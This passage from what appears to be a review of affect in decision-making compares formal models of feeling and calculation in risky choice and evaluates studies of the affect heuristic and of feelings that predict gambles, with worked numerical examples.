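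With losses, the same property can lead Mukherjee's model to predict that a person will refuse a small bet but accept a large one. With g at 0.85, the original coin toss has a total of −1.7, and the person refuses it. If the toss pays 10,000 or loses 5,000, the total is +62, and the person accepts. It seems unlikely that many people who turn down the small bet would take the large one. A deliberative term that was cautious about large sums could prevent this, but it would add another parameter.

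### Paying to override a feeling

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Bhatia (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, also keep feeling and deliberation apart. In their model, deliberation can override feeling, but doing so takes willpower. For an option x, the idea is:

V(x) = U(x) − h · [M(x*) − M(x)]

U(x) is the value of option x on reflection. M(x) is how strongly feeling draws the person towards x, and x* is the option with the strongest pull. The bracket measures how far the person must go against feeling to choose x, and h is the value lost for each unit of resistance. This loss rises when willpower is low or the mind is busy with something else.

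For the coin toss, let U be the expected value and M the affective average from Mukherjee's model. Both are zero for refusing. For accepting, U is 25 and M is −6.4, so feeling lowers the value of accepting to 25 − 6.4h. The person accepts when h is 1 (a total of +18.6) and refuses when h is 5 (−7.0). The choice switches at an h of 3.9.

This is Mukherjee's threshold in another form, because a g of 0.80 gives feeling 3.9 times the weight of calculation. M(x*) is the same for every option in a choice, so it drops out of the comparison and the person chooses the option with the highest U + hM. If the two models use the same curves, no single set of choices can distinguish them. The willpower model adds a claim about when the balance between feeling and calculation should shift.

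That claim could be tested by having people hold a long number in memory while they choose, assuming that this does not alter how the outcomes feel. The willpower model predicts that they will refuse favourable coin tosses more often, because resisting the fear of loss has become harder. They should also buy bad lottery tickets more often. A 1% chance of 100 for a price of 5 loses 4 on average, but the affective term weights winning and losing equally, which gives an M of about +23. A person declines the ticket when h is 0.1 and buys it when h is 1. A general rise in loss aversion would make both bets less attractive. To reproduce the predicted pattern, a model that only rescales gains and losses would have to shift its multipliers in opposite directions for the two bets.

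Some evidence supports effects of this kind. Schneider cites experiments in which mental load increased people's aversion to small risks. He also cites a large study by Ariel Rubinstein in which slow responders chose the option with the higher expected value more often than fast responders did. Several studies have found that people with stronger cognitive skills follow expected value more closely in their choices, though one by Ola Andersson and colleagues found no such link.

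However, load may simply cause mistakes. If nearly everyone accepts good bets and declines bad ones, random errors will lead people to refuse more good bets and accept more bad ones. Testing bets on which feeling and calculation agree would help to separate the two explanations. Random errors should worsen choices on those bets too, whereas under the willpower model load should do no harm because there is no opposing feeling to resist.

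### Feeling that hardly responds to quantity

Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich (2004) distinguish valuing by calculation, which depends on how much of something there is, from valuing by feeling, which depends on what the thing is and changes little with the amount. In one of their experiments, people who saw each panda as a picture offered about as much to save one as to save four, while people who saw each panda as a dot offered more to save four.

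A compact way to write the idea is

V = F^φ · S^(1 − φ)

where S is the quantity, F is the intensity of the feeling that the thing evokes and φ is the degree to which the person values by feeling. Affect thus enters twice, through F and through φ. When φ is 0, value is proportional to quantity. When φ is 1, only the feeling counts, and four pandas are worth the same as one. At 0.5, four pandas are worth twice as much as one.

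With φ at 0.12 and F at 1, this equation is exactly prospect theory's 1992 value function for gains, x^0.88. F scales the whole curve up or down, much like the multipliers on gains and losses, while φ changes its exponent. Hsee and Rottenstreich's distinction therefore suggests that diminishing sensitivity depends partly on feeling.

A lower exponent raises the gain a person needs to accept the coin toss. If the 1992 loss aversion and decision weights are kept, and the gain and the loss evoke equally intense feelings, then setting φ to 0.5 makes the exponent 0.5. The gain needed to make up for an even chance of losing 50 then rises from about 137 to about 295. A person who responds less to amounts is less reassured by a prize twice the possible loss. At the extreme, all gains would feel the same, whatever their size, and loss aversion would make the person refuse every such toss.

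This proposal differs from the multipliers in how much value rises when the amount doubles. Under prospect theory with an exponent of 0.88, doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84, whatever m₊ is. With φ at 0.5 the factor is 1.41, and with φ at 1 doubling the gain doesn't change its value. A strong feeling can therefore raise the value of a small amount and lower that of a large one, whereas a constant multiplier above 1 raises both. For example, if F is 50 and φ is 0.5, then 25 units are worth 35, which is more than their value by calculation, and 100 units are worth 71, which is less.

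### Mood as a multiplier on rewards

Hsee and Rottenstreich deal with integral affect, the feeling that the thing itself evokes. Eran Eldar and Yael Niv (2015) deal mainly with incidental affect. In their model, mood changes how large a reward seems when it arrives:

perceived reward = r · f^mood

The actual reward is r. Mood runs from −1 to 1, rising when recent rewards have been better than expected and falling when they have been worse. The constant f sets how strongly mood affects a person's perception of rewards. When f is 1, mood has no effect. When f is 1.2, a reward of 100 seems like 120 in the best mood and 83 in the worst.

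Of the four proposals, this one most resembles the multiplier illustration. The difference is that the person is learning from experience, and updates an estimate of what an option is worth after each reward:

new estimate = old estimate + η · (perceived reward − old estimate)

The learning rate η is the share of the gap that each reward closes. If two slot machines always pay 100, someone who plays one for long enough in the best of moods comes to value it at close to 120, and values the other at about 83 after playing it in the worst. Back in a neutral mood, they should still prefer the first machine. If η is 0.1, ten more plays in a neutral mood lower the first estimate only from 120 to 107. A multiplier that depends on present feeling would return to 1 as soon as the mood passed, making the two machines equally attractive. Researchers could therefore test between the two models by checking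 whether a mood still affects people's choices after it has passed.

Eldar and Niv had people play slot machines before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw meant to change their mood. Among people who reported unstable moods, the draw biased how they valued the machines in the direction the model predicts. The equations also suggest a possible reason for this instability. A good mood makes rewards seem better than expected, and these surprises improve the mood further. Eventually expectations rise so far that ordinary rewards disappoint, and mood falls.

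The formula concerns rewards and is hard to extend to losses. If a good mood enlarged losses as well as rewards, it would act like the excitement that raises both multipliers, and a happy person would be slightly less inclined to accept the coin toss. Isen's result was in the same direction, but she attributed it to people protecting their mood. The model would need a separate rule for losses to predict that happy people see more benefit and less risk.

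### Liking, and rivals with the same equations

None of the four equations produces the inverse risk-benefit relationship from liking or disliking alone. Mukherjee's comes closest. If its total for the coin toss is split into gains and losses, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the benefit from 39 to 31 and raises the risk from 30 to 34. But g measures how much a person relies on feeling, not whether the feeling is good or bad. The result also depends on k, because when k is 0.5, raising g increases both the benefit and the risk. To represent liking, the affective term would need something like the two multipliers, and g would then set how much the multipliers mattered.

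An experiment that varied only the odds or only the amounts could support one of these proposals without testing the other. Mukherjee's affective term ignores probability but responds to amounts much as prospect theory does, so it does not predict that people will value four pandas about the same as one. Hsee and Rottenstreich's formula has no term for probability, so it does not predict how people's valuations will differ between a 1% and a 99% chance unless one treats a chance as another kind of quantity.

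Passing such a test would count against a model that only rescales gains and losses, but it would not show that feeling was responsible. *Establishing the laws of preferential choice behavior* (Bhatia, Loomes and Read, 2021) classifies more than 150 models of choice by their mathematical properties. It puts Mukherjee's model and the willpower model in a group of models that compare the stated probabilities with equal chances for every outcome. The group also includes a model of noisy memory retrieval and one of distracted attention, neither of which needs a variable for feeling. A person can put similar prices on a 1% and a 99% chance because they half-forget the odds or because they are too frightened to care about them.

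*An Ontology of Decision Models* (He, Zhao and Bhatia, 2020) measures this kind of overlap by simulating choices from one model and checking how well another can fit them. Applied to these proposals, the method could find gambles for which they predict different choices before anyone runs an experiment. It could not show whether the weight on equal chances comes from fear or from forgetting. To test that, researchers would have to change how people feel about an outcome while keeping its amount, its odds and their memory of both the same, and then see whether people respond differently to the odds.

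## Studies of how people judge risk and benefit

Most research on the affect heuristic relies on ratings instead of choices. Researchers ask people how risky and how beneficial various activities are, then check whether the two ratings are correlated. Many of these studies are surveys, but a few are experiments in which researchers first change something, such as how long people have to answer or what they have just read.

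### What surveys correlate

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured the relationship between perceived risk and benefit by correlation and by the distance between a person's two ratings of the same activity. For example, someone who gives pesticides a 6 for risk and a 2 for benefit has a distance of 4. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, describe the result as U-shaped, with larger distances among people who liked or disliked an activity than among people who felt neutral about it. The affect heuristic predicts this, because a strong feeling should push one rating up and the other down.

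Correlations between perceived risk and perceived benefit are harder to interpret because researchers calculate them in several ways, which can give very different results. They can average everyone's ratings of each activity and correlate the averages, correlate one person's ratings of many activities, or correlate many people's ratings of one activity.

In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) analysed ratings of 64 activities by 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35. One group rated both risk and benefit, another rated only risk, and a third rated only benefit. Average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.85 in the first group and at −0.86 between the other two, so the pattern doesn't depend on people adjusting one answer to fit the other.

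Averaging ratings across people strengthens the correlation because individual differences cancel out. When Skagerlund and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each person who gave both ratings, the mean was −0.50. The choice of activities also affects the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in a follow-up study gave taking ecstasy an average of 6.28 for risk and 1.65 for benefit, and reading 1.42 for risk and 6.10 for benefit. Someone with no feelings about either activity could easily give similar ratings. The list also included shoplifting and taking cocaine, the kind of useless and dangerous activities that societies ban. The correlation was −0.92 for health-related activities and −0.35 for recreation, which included chess and television.

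Correlating different people's ratings of one activity avoids this problem, since everyone is judging the same thing. In *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2016) surveyed people in Britain about unlawful downloading. Perceived benefit and perceived legal risk correlated at −0.15 among 658 people asked about music and −0.20 among 737 asked about e-books. Benefit ratings accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation in risk ratings.

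### Why a correlation cannot identify feeling as the cause

Watson and colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for the negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but they did not ask people how they felt about file sharing. Something other than feeling could produce the same correlation. For example, someone who knows the software well may find downloading more useful and getting caught easier to avoid. That person would rate the benefit high and the risk low whether or not they liked file sharing.

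Measuring liking helps, but it does not show whether the liking came before the judgements of risk and benefit. A resident may dislike a reactor because she has concluded that it is dangerous and unnecessary. Her dislike would then correlate with both ratings without having caused either. Finucane and colleagues also acknowledge that people may report a "net" judgement when asked only about risk. A commuter who thinks driving is dangerous but well worth it might call it fairly safe, meaning that the benefits outweigh the risks. Asking separate groups about risk and benefit does not prevent this, because each person can still weigh the two before answering.

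A survey about self-driving cars shows that results can depend on which feeling researchers measure. In *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars*, Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019) asked 1,484 American drivers how they usually felt when driving an ordinary car, and how risky and beneficial they thought a self-driving car would be. The risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.46, although Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, cite the survey as a failure to find the inverse relationship. The survey did contradict the prediction about negative feeling, because drivers who reported more fear, anger or distress rated self-driving cars as both riskier and more beneficial when driving experience, knowledge, gender and other factors were held constant.

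This is weaker evidence against the affect heuristic than it may seem, because the feelings were about driving, not about self-driving cars. A person who hates driving has a reason to want a car that drives itself, but may still be nervous about getting into one. Negative feeling was also only slightly related to perceived risk, with a simple correlation of 0.02, and all the factors in the analysis together explained 3% of the variation in risk ratings. Raue and colleagues say they might have found something different if they had asked about feelings towards self-driving cars.

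### Do careful thinkers show a weaker relationship?

If the inverse relationship comes from a quick feeling, people who tend to question their first reactions should show less of it. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this on 41 university students with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

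Students with higher scores had weaker inverse relationships between their risk and benefit ratings. The correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.32 (p = 0.043) after adjustment for general intelligence. Working memory and the ability to suppress distracting information had no clear link to the strength of the inverse relationship. The researchers gave eight cognitive tests to a small group, so a result this close to the usual significance threshold could be due to chance, and they urge caution.

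Sleboda and Lagerkvist surveyed 3,228 Swedes about their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, and asked them to rate the harms and benefits of pesticides, vaccination, food additives and two uses of gene technology. Among the 635 people with the highest need for cognition, harm and benefit to humans correlated negatively for all five technologies, from −0.39 to −0.60. Among the 500 with the lowest, the correlations were all positive, from 0.34 to 0.44. These results were the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

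Careless answering could explain the positive correlations. If some people give high numbers to everything and others give low numbers, their ratings of harm and benefit will rise and fall together. The need for cognition questionnaire would place many such people in the low group, because agreement indicates enjoying thought on only 12 of its 30 statements and disliking it on the other 18. Someone who chose "agree" every time would score 84, below the cut-off of about 87.5. The low group also barely distinguished between technologies, with average attitudes of 50 out of 100 towards pesticides and 59 towards vaccination, compared with 29 and 76 in the high group.

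The negative correlations in the high group are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that enjoying thinking does not stop people from judging risk and benefit as opposites. Even people in this group with neutral attitudes rated harm and benefit quite differently, which conflicts with Alhakami and Slovic's U-shape. People who enjoy thinking may have more reasons for judging a technology good or bad overall, and those reasons could separate the ratings even if feeling has little influence. Enjoying thinking is also different from resisting a tempting wrong answer, so the two studies may have measured different things.

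### Rating hazards against the clock

Finucane and colleagues tried to increase people's reliance on feeling by giving them less time to answer. In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and surfing. Half could take as long as they liked. The other half watched a clock on the screen turn from green to red over 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered.

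The experiment gives the three kinds of correlation side by side:

| Correlation between risk and benefit | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of all 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| One person's ratings of 21 items (mean) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Different people's ratings of one item (mean) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The one-person correlations leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings strongly influenced the averages. The largest change is in the last row, where the correlation across people for alcoholic drinks went from 0.07 without time pressure to −0.71 with it. The correlation changed in the same direction for 19 of the 23 items, and mobile phones were among the four exceptions.

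The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit grew stronger under time pressure. If it came from net judgements, it should have weakened, because a net judgement requires two estimates and a subtraction, and people in a hurry should make fewer of them. Mukherjee's model could represent the stronger relationship by raising g, the weight on feeling, when time is short. In the multiplier illustration, m₊ and m₋ would have to move further apart, and the illustration doesn't explain why they should.

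The evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between the one-person correlations only just reached p = 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The correlations for single items are imprecise because they came from groups of 26 and 28 people. The time pressure was also mild, with hurried students spending about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating and the others 5.5 seconds. Time pressure also favours any quick answer, including one that doesn't come from feeling. A student who has often heard that alcohol is bad for you can use that memory for both ratings without feeling anything about alcohol at the time.

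### Describing one attribute and measuring the other

The second experiment by Finucane and colleagues is a stronger test because it changes people's ratings directly. They had 213 students at the University of Oregon rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. The researchers randomly assigned each student one type of text for all three technologies, describing either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit.

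The texts discussed only one attribute. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for instance, mentioned federal inspectors and a good safety record, but no advantages. The affect heuristic nevertheless predicts a change in the rating of the other attribute:

| What the text describes | Expected change in feeling | Predicted change in the other rating |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | More negative | Benefit falls |
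| Low risk | More positive | Benefit rises |
| High benefit | More positive | Risk falls |
| Low benefit | More negative | Risk rises |

As intended, the low-risk text on nuclear power lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average rating that the text did not directly address moved in the predicted direction. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives.

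Individual responses were more mixed. Only half the time did the texts move the rating of the attribute they described in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. When the described rating did not change, the other rating moved as predicted in 20% of cases and the opposite way in 15%. The effect is therefore a group tendency that does not reliably predict how an individual reader will respond.

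Finucane and colleagues summarised the strength of the effect with a correlation of −0.75. For each of the 12 combinations, they divided the average change in each rating by its standard error, then correlated the 12 pairs of results. The correlation describes how closely the group averages followed the predicted pattern. It does not show that individual students who raised a risk rating a lot reliably lowered the benefit rating by a similar amount.

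### A larger replication

Efendic and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They used the original texts and the same three technologies, and collected ratings before and after reading. They registered their plans in advance and excluded people who guessed the hypothesis. Unlike the original analysis, their analysis accounted for each person rating three technologies.

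The table gives the average change in each rating. The figures for the described attribute are calculated from the study's regression coefficients and apply to people with average starting ratings.

| Text | Change in the described rating | Change in the other rating |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Risk: about +1.2 | Benefit: −1.01 |
| Low risk | Risk: about −1.6 | Benefit: +0.74 |
| High benefit | Benefit: about +1.2 | Risk: −0.62 |
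| Low benefit | Benefit: about −1.1 | Risk: −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. People who read only about dangers rated the technologies about one point less beneficial, a change nearly as large as the one in their risk ratings. Both national samples showed the pattern. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so this is good evidence that information about one attribute can change judgements of the other.

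The fourth prediction, that low-benefit texts would raise perceived risk, failed. The texts made people think the technologies were less beneficial, so people evidently read and believed them, but perceived risk fell very slightly. The two exceptions in the original experiment were also low-benefit texts, which makes sampling error a less likely explanation.

### Comparing the value model with the four changes

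These changes allow a rough test of whether feeling alters the values of gains and losses. A shift in loss aversion alone cannot explain the two largest changes in the other rating, because both were changes in perceived benefit.

The version with two multipliers does better. In the earlier illustration, liking and dislike each changed both appraisals by about 17% or 18%. If all four texts altered feeling by the same amount, and ratings followed the appraisals, the changes in the other rating should have been about equal in size, with dislike raising perceived risk about as much as liking lowered it.

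The observed changes don't fit this, even allowing for some drift, since people might rate the unmentioned attribute a little lower the second time whatever they read. The experiment had no group that read a neutral text, so the size of any drift is unknown. The closest fit combines a drift of −0.26 with an effect of feeling of 0.56 in either direction. It predicts a change of −0.82 after the high-risk and high-benefit texts, and +0.30 after the low-risk and low-benefit texts. The predictions for the low-risk and low-benefit texts are each wrong by 0.44, while the standard errors of the observed changes are only about 0.05.

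Either of two simple assumptions would repair the model. One is that texts about risk alter feeling more than texts about benefit do. The other is that all four texts alter feeling equally, but benefit ratings respond to feeling more than risk ratings do. In the multiplier illustration, this second assumption would mean that feeling changes m₊ more than m₋. With an effect of 0.88 on benefit ratings, 0.24 on risk ratings and the same drift, all four predictions come within about 0.12 of the results.

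The good fit means little because it takes three adjustable numbers to match four results. The two repairs also make the same predictions in this experiment, because the rating the text doesn't address is always benefit when the text is about risk, and risk when it is about benefit. Researchers would have to ask people how they felt about each technology after reading to tell the repairs apart. The first repair would be right if the low-benefit text left feeling unchanged, and the second if people disliked the technology more but still didn't think it riskier.

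### Why the low-benefit text may have had no effect on risk

Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a low benefit may not stir much feeling. The texts make this plausible, because a reader could believe the low-benefit ones and feel much the same as before. The high-risk text on nuclear power mentions Chernobyl, plutonium and waste that needs guarding for thousands of years. The low-benefit text explains that solar power, wind turbines and energy conservation could replace the electricity from reactors. The low-benefit text on natural gas points out that gas cannot run a refrigerator motor or replace electric lighting.

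They also suggest that people pay more attention to risks than to benefits. This fits the strong effects of both risk texts, but it does not easily explain why the low-benefit text did not raise perceived risk, when people evidently paid enough attention to benefits for the high-benefit text to lower it by 0.62.

They also suggest that people may know that technologies that are both useless and dangerous rarely survive. A reader who learns that a technology has little benefit might therefore infer that it is fairly safe, which could cancel out the effect of disliking it. But by the same reasoning, readers of the high-risk text should infer that a dangerous technology still in use presumably has some large benefit. They should then have raised their benefit ratings, or at least lowered them less. Instead, they lowered them by more than any other group changed the rating its text did not address.

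The low-benefit result is also a problem for the idea that people report net judgements. If people subtract benefits from risks when rating risk, they should rate a technology with lower benefits as riskier. This explanation and the one based on feeling lead to the same four predictions, so the three that succeeded do not favour either explanation, and the one that failed counts against both.

The wording of the questions could also matter. Efendic and colleagues note that some people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. The high-risk text would then lower the benefit rating because the person is answering roughly the same question twice. Asking about specific consequences, such as how many deaths a reactor might cause or how much electricity it would supply, could reduce this problem. Raue and colleagues cite earlier work in which more concrete judgements weakened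 or removed the inverse relationship.

### The mediation analysis

A mediation analysis tests whether one variable affects another through a third. To test the affect heuristic this way, researchers would check whether a text about a technology's risk or benefit changes how people feel about the technology, and whether that feeling then changes their rating of the attribute the text did not describe. Efendic and colleagues instead used the rating of the attribute the text did describe as the third variable, and did not measure how people felt about the technologies.

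They analyzed the "high" and "low" texts separately and estimated indirect effects of −0.54 (95% interval −0.61 to −0.47) for the high texts and 0.55 (0.48 to 0.62) for the low texts. Broadly, people who changed their rating of the attribute described in the text tended to change their rating of the other in the opposite direction. The estimate for the low texts pools those about risk with those about benefit, so it does not show that the low-benefit texts raised perceived risk.

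Three explanations would fit this pattern. A change in feeling could have moved both ratings, as the affect heuristic proposes. People could also have decided that nuclear power is riskier and then reasoned that it must be less beneficial. Or reading about accidents could have made it harder to think of advantages.

The analysis also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because the researchers determined which text each person read but not how much that person's rating of the described attribute would change. Among people who read the same high-risk text, those who became more worried may have differed in many ways from those who didn't. The link between the two changes in rating is therefore another correlation, with the same ambiguity as those in surveys. Efendic and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and they say neither their study nor the original shows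 that affect is responsible.

### Pleasant moods and a natural disaster

The only feeling the replication measured was incidental mood, which might affect judgments in several ways. People could mistake their mood for a reaction to the technology and so rely on feeling more. An unpleasant mood could raise every risk rating and lower every benefit rating, leaving the link between changes in the two much the same. Or a pleasant mood could weaken people's reactions to bad news about a technology.

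Efendic and colleagues asked the American participants to rate how pleasant and how energised they felt. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit was somewhat stronger among people who felt more pleasant (p = 0.025), while feeling energised made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that people in a pleasant mood rely more on mental shortcuts, including the affect heuristic. But few participants felt bad, so the result mostly reflects a difference between people who felt good and people who felt less good. The effect was small and was one of several the researchers tested.

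*The affect heuristic, mortality salience, and risk* (Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic, 2014) reports a survey of 733 Swedes in the months after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. It asked about their feelings and about the risks and benefits of everyday activities. Affect was associated with higher perceived risk and stronger correlations between risk and benefit. The respondents rated feelings they already had, although Efendic and colleagues describe the study as an experiment that manipulated negative mood.

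The two results may be compatible. Strong feelings, good or bad, could make people rely more on affect, and neither study covered the full range from very bad to very good moods. The tsunami survey also compared people's ratings of risk and benefit at one time, while the replication compared how much the two ratings changed after reading. People who felt bad after the tsunami might also have been thinking about the disaster itself, so their ratings may reflect more than mood.

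An earlier experiment did manipulate feelings about the tsunami. In *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2008) reminded some Swedish undergraduates of the disaster and not others. None had been directly affected. The reminder changed how the students perceived risks. The effect depended partly on how easily thoughts came to mind, and perceived risk was greater when they came more easily. A reminder of a disaster brings back facts as well as feelings, so using one to change people's feelings may also change what they are thinking about.

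## Predicting gambles from reported feelings

In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) asked people how it felt to win or lose various sums of money, then used the answers to predict which gambles the same people would accept. Ratings of risk and benefit do not show these feelings or choices. If prospect theory's value function also describes how outcomes feel, a curve drawn from reported feelings should have a similar shape and predict the same choices.

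### Rating feelings and choosing gambles

The analysis covers 56 people, mostly in their twenties, who each started with £12 and completed two tasks. In the feelings task, people saw an amount between £0.20 and £12 and whether they could win or lose it. They then picked one of two shapes, one of which led to that win or loss and the other to no change. The shapes were new each time, so nobody could learn which to pick. In half of the blocks, people rated before picking how happy or unhappy they expected a given result to make them. In the other half, they rated how they felt after seeing the result.

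In the gambling task, each person made about 300 choices between a 50-50 gamble and a sure amount, with the same range of sums. Mixed gambles combined a possible gain with a possible loss, and the alternative was a sure £0. The other gambles involved only gains or only losses. For example, a person might choose between a sure gain and an even chance of a larger gain or nothing. The researchers paid everyone according to two randomly chosen trials.

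### The feeling function

Charpentier and colleagues measured each feeling as a distance from the rating for the matching zero outcome, such as failing to win £10. They then fitted ten possible curves to each person's ratings. After a penalty for extra parameters, the best was

F(x) = β · x^ρ for gains (x > 0)

F(x) = −β · |x|^ρ for losses (x < 0)

This is prospect theory's value function without λ. The multiplier β, which sets how strongly a person's feelings respond to money, averaged 0.857 for expected feelings and 0.819 for experienced ones. The exponent ρ, which sets the curvature, averaged 0.512 for expected feelings and 0.425 for experienced ones. Doubling a gain therefore multiplied the expected feeling by about 1.43 and the experienced feeling by about 1.34. Under the 1992 exponent, doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84.

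Experienced feelings flattened out sooner than expected feelings as the stakes rose, so people overestimated their reactions more at higher stakes. With the average parameters, the expected feeling is about 5% stronger than the experienced one at £1 and 30% stronger at £12.

Using separate parameters for gains and losses did not improve the curves' fit enough to justify the added complexity. In these ratings, losing £10 felt about as bad as winning £10 felt good.

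Some of the curvature may come from the rating scale having a fixed top and bottom. Someone who rates a £6 win close to "extremely happy" can't rate a £12 win much higher, even if it feels much better.

### From feelings to choices

The next step was to turn feelings into a probability of gambling:

p(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−[ω_S · F(S) + ω_G · F(G) + ω_L · F(L)])

S is the sure amount, G is the gamble's gain and L is its loss. The feelings about G and L are halved because each outcome has a 50% chance. The feeling about S has its sign reversed because a more attractive sure amount makes people less likely to gamble. The three weights, ω, measure how much each feeling counts in a person's choices. Charpentier and colleagues estimated them separately for each participant.

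Suppose someone can choose between a sure £0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning £10 or losing £6. With the average parameters for expected feelings, the gain contributes 0.857 × 10^0.512 × 0.5 = 1.39, the loss contributes −0.857 × 6^0.512 × 0.5 = −1.07, and the sure £0 contributes nothing. The weights in the table are invented for illustration.

| Weight on gain (ω_G) | Weight on loss (ω_L) | Weighted total | Chance of gambling |
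|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.32 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | −0.75 | 32% |

All three people feel equally good about winning £10 and equally bad about losing £6. They differ only in how much weight they give the feeling about the loss when they choose. The feeling function is so curved that winning £10 is only 1.3 times as intense as losing £6, so a small extra weight on the loss is enough to make the gamble unattractive.

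### How well feelings predicted choices

Charpentier and colleagues compared the feeling models with five models based on amounts of money. One used the amounts themselves and another used their logarithms. The other three came from prospect theory and adjusted the amounts for each person's loss aversion, risk aversion or both. The researchers estimated these aversions from half of the choices and ran all the models on the other half, so that the estimates weren't tested on the choices that had produced them. In 99 of 100 random splits of the data, the feeling models predicted choices better than all five money-based models.

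This is good evidence that the ratings predict choices, but it doesn't establish that they do so because they measure feeling. The feeling function has the same form as a prospect-theory value function, and its main advantage may be that its curvature is estimated from well over a hundred ratings instead of from noisy choices. The study didn't also have people rate how large each sum seemed, and a curve fitted to those ratings might have predicted their gambles equally well.

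A further analysis came closer to separating feelings from amounts by using both to predict the same choices. People gave more weight to feelings about losses than to feelings about gains, but no more weight to the amounts lost than to the amounts gained. People with a larger gap between the two feeling weights were also more loss-averse (a correlation of 0.56 for expected feelings) and gambled less (−0.61). Some correlation is unsurprising because the weights, loss aversion and rate of gambling all come from the same person's choices.

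### Loss aversion as a weight on feelings

In mixed gambles, feelings about losses carried more weight than feelings about gains. The researchers found no clear difference in gambles with only gains or only losses. They suggest that a loss attracts more attention than a gain when the two compete within one choice. In a follow-up experiment, people rated a gain and a loss in the same trial and still reported equally strong feelings about both, so seeing them together does not seem to be enough to make the loss feel stronger.

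The evidence for the gap in mixed gambles is more precise than the evidence that the gap differs between mixed and other gambles. For expected feelings, the 95% interval for the gap was 1.67 to 5.71 in mixed gambles and −3.25 to 7.71 in the others, so the gap in the others could be just as large. However, a direct test gave evidence that the gap depended on the type of gamble (p = 0.013).

If the result is right, loss aversion may come from the weight people give their feelings when they choose, rather than from the feelings themselves. The 2026 model instead puts λ inside the risk appraisal. Someone who rates a possible loss without having to choose would have no reason to apply the extra weight, so their rating would leave out λ, as in the alternative that Fox-Glassman and Weber describe.

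Ratings of feelings could also help separate λ from the two multipliers, which choices alone cannot do. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain in someone's choices, ratings can indicate whether the loss feels twice as strong as the gain, or equally strong but gets twice the weight. But Charpentier and colleagues did not try to change anyone's feelings, and their gains and losses came from arbitrary shapes that nobody had reason to like or dislike. Their study supports a link between feelings about outcomes and choices, but does not test whether liking the source of an outcome changes its value.

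### Do losses feel stronger than gains?

Using ratings of feeling to predict gambles assumes that a point on the unhappy side of the scale represents as much feeling as a point on the happy side. McGraw, Larsen and colleagues (2010) dispute this in *Comparing Gains and Losses*, arguing that people naturally judge a loss against other losses and a gain against other gains. "Very unhappy" then means very unhappy for a loss, so a loss and a gain can get equally extreme ratings even when one is felt more strongly.

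*Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking* (Mellers, Yin and Berman, 2021) describes a test by McGraw's group that used an imaginary coin toss for $200. When people rated their feelings about winning and losing separately, the two ratings were almost equally strong, but when asked which feeling would be more intense, most chose the loss. These direct comparisons also predicted who would accept the gamble, which the group took as a reason to prefer them.

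Charpentier and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second follow-up, in which people rated their feelings about gains and losses on a single scale of intensity instead of a scale from unhappy to happy. The ratings were still symmetrical. The remaining difference may be the stakes, since £12 is much less than $200. Charpentier and colleagues accept that an asymmetry could appear with larger sums. In three experiments, Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues (*When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses*, 2007) even found the reverse of loss aversion for small outcomes. They propose that people can easily talk themselves out of minding a small loss.

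Mellers and colleagues argue instead that the results are mixed because researchers often assume people start out feeling neutral. In an earlier study, Berman and Mellers asked 151 people how they felt before they imagined the $200 coin toss. The average was 1.34 on a scale from −5 to +5. Feelings about winning averaged 4.26 and feelings about losing −3.54, so winning seems slightly more intense when measured from zero. Measured from 1.34, however, the loss changed feelings by 4.88 points and the gain by 2.92.

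The asymmetry reversed when the starting point was unpleasant. People who imagined a 20-minute commute expected an extra 20 minutes to lower their mood by 4.24 points and a saving of 20 minutes to raise it by 2.22. Those who imagined a 40-minute commute expected a drop of 2.02 and a rise of 3.74. Yet when other people compared the two changes directly, 82% of those with the 40-minute commute said the longer journey would produce the stronger emotion. Ratings and direct comparisons can produce opposite results, and it is not obvious which measures the feeling better.

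The choice of starting point probably does not explain the symmetry in Charpentier and colleagues' data. They found the same symmetry when they instead measured feelings from the middle of the scale or, for experienced feelings, from the previous rating.

### Expected losses and experienced losses

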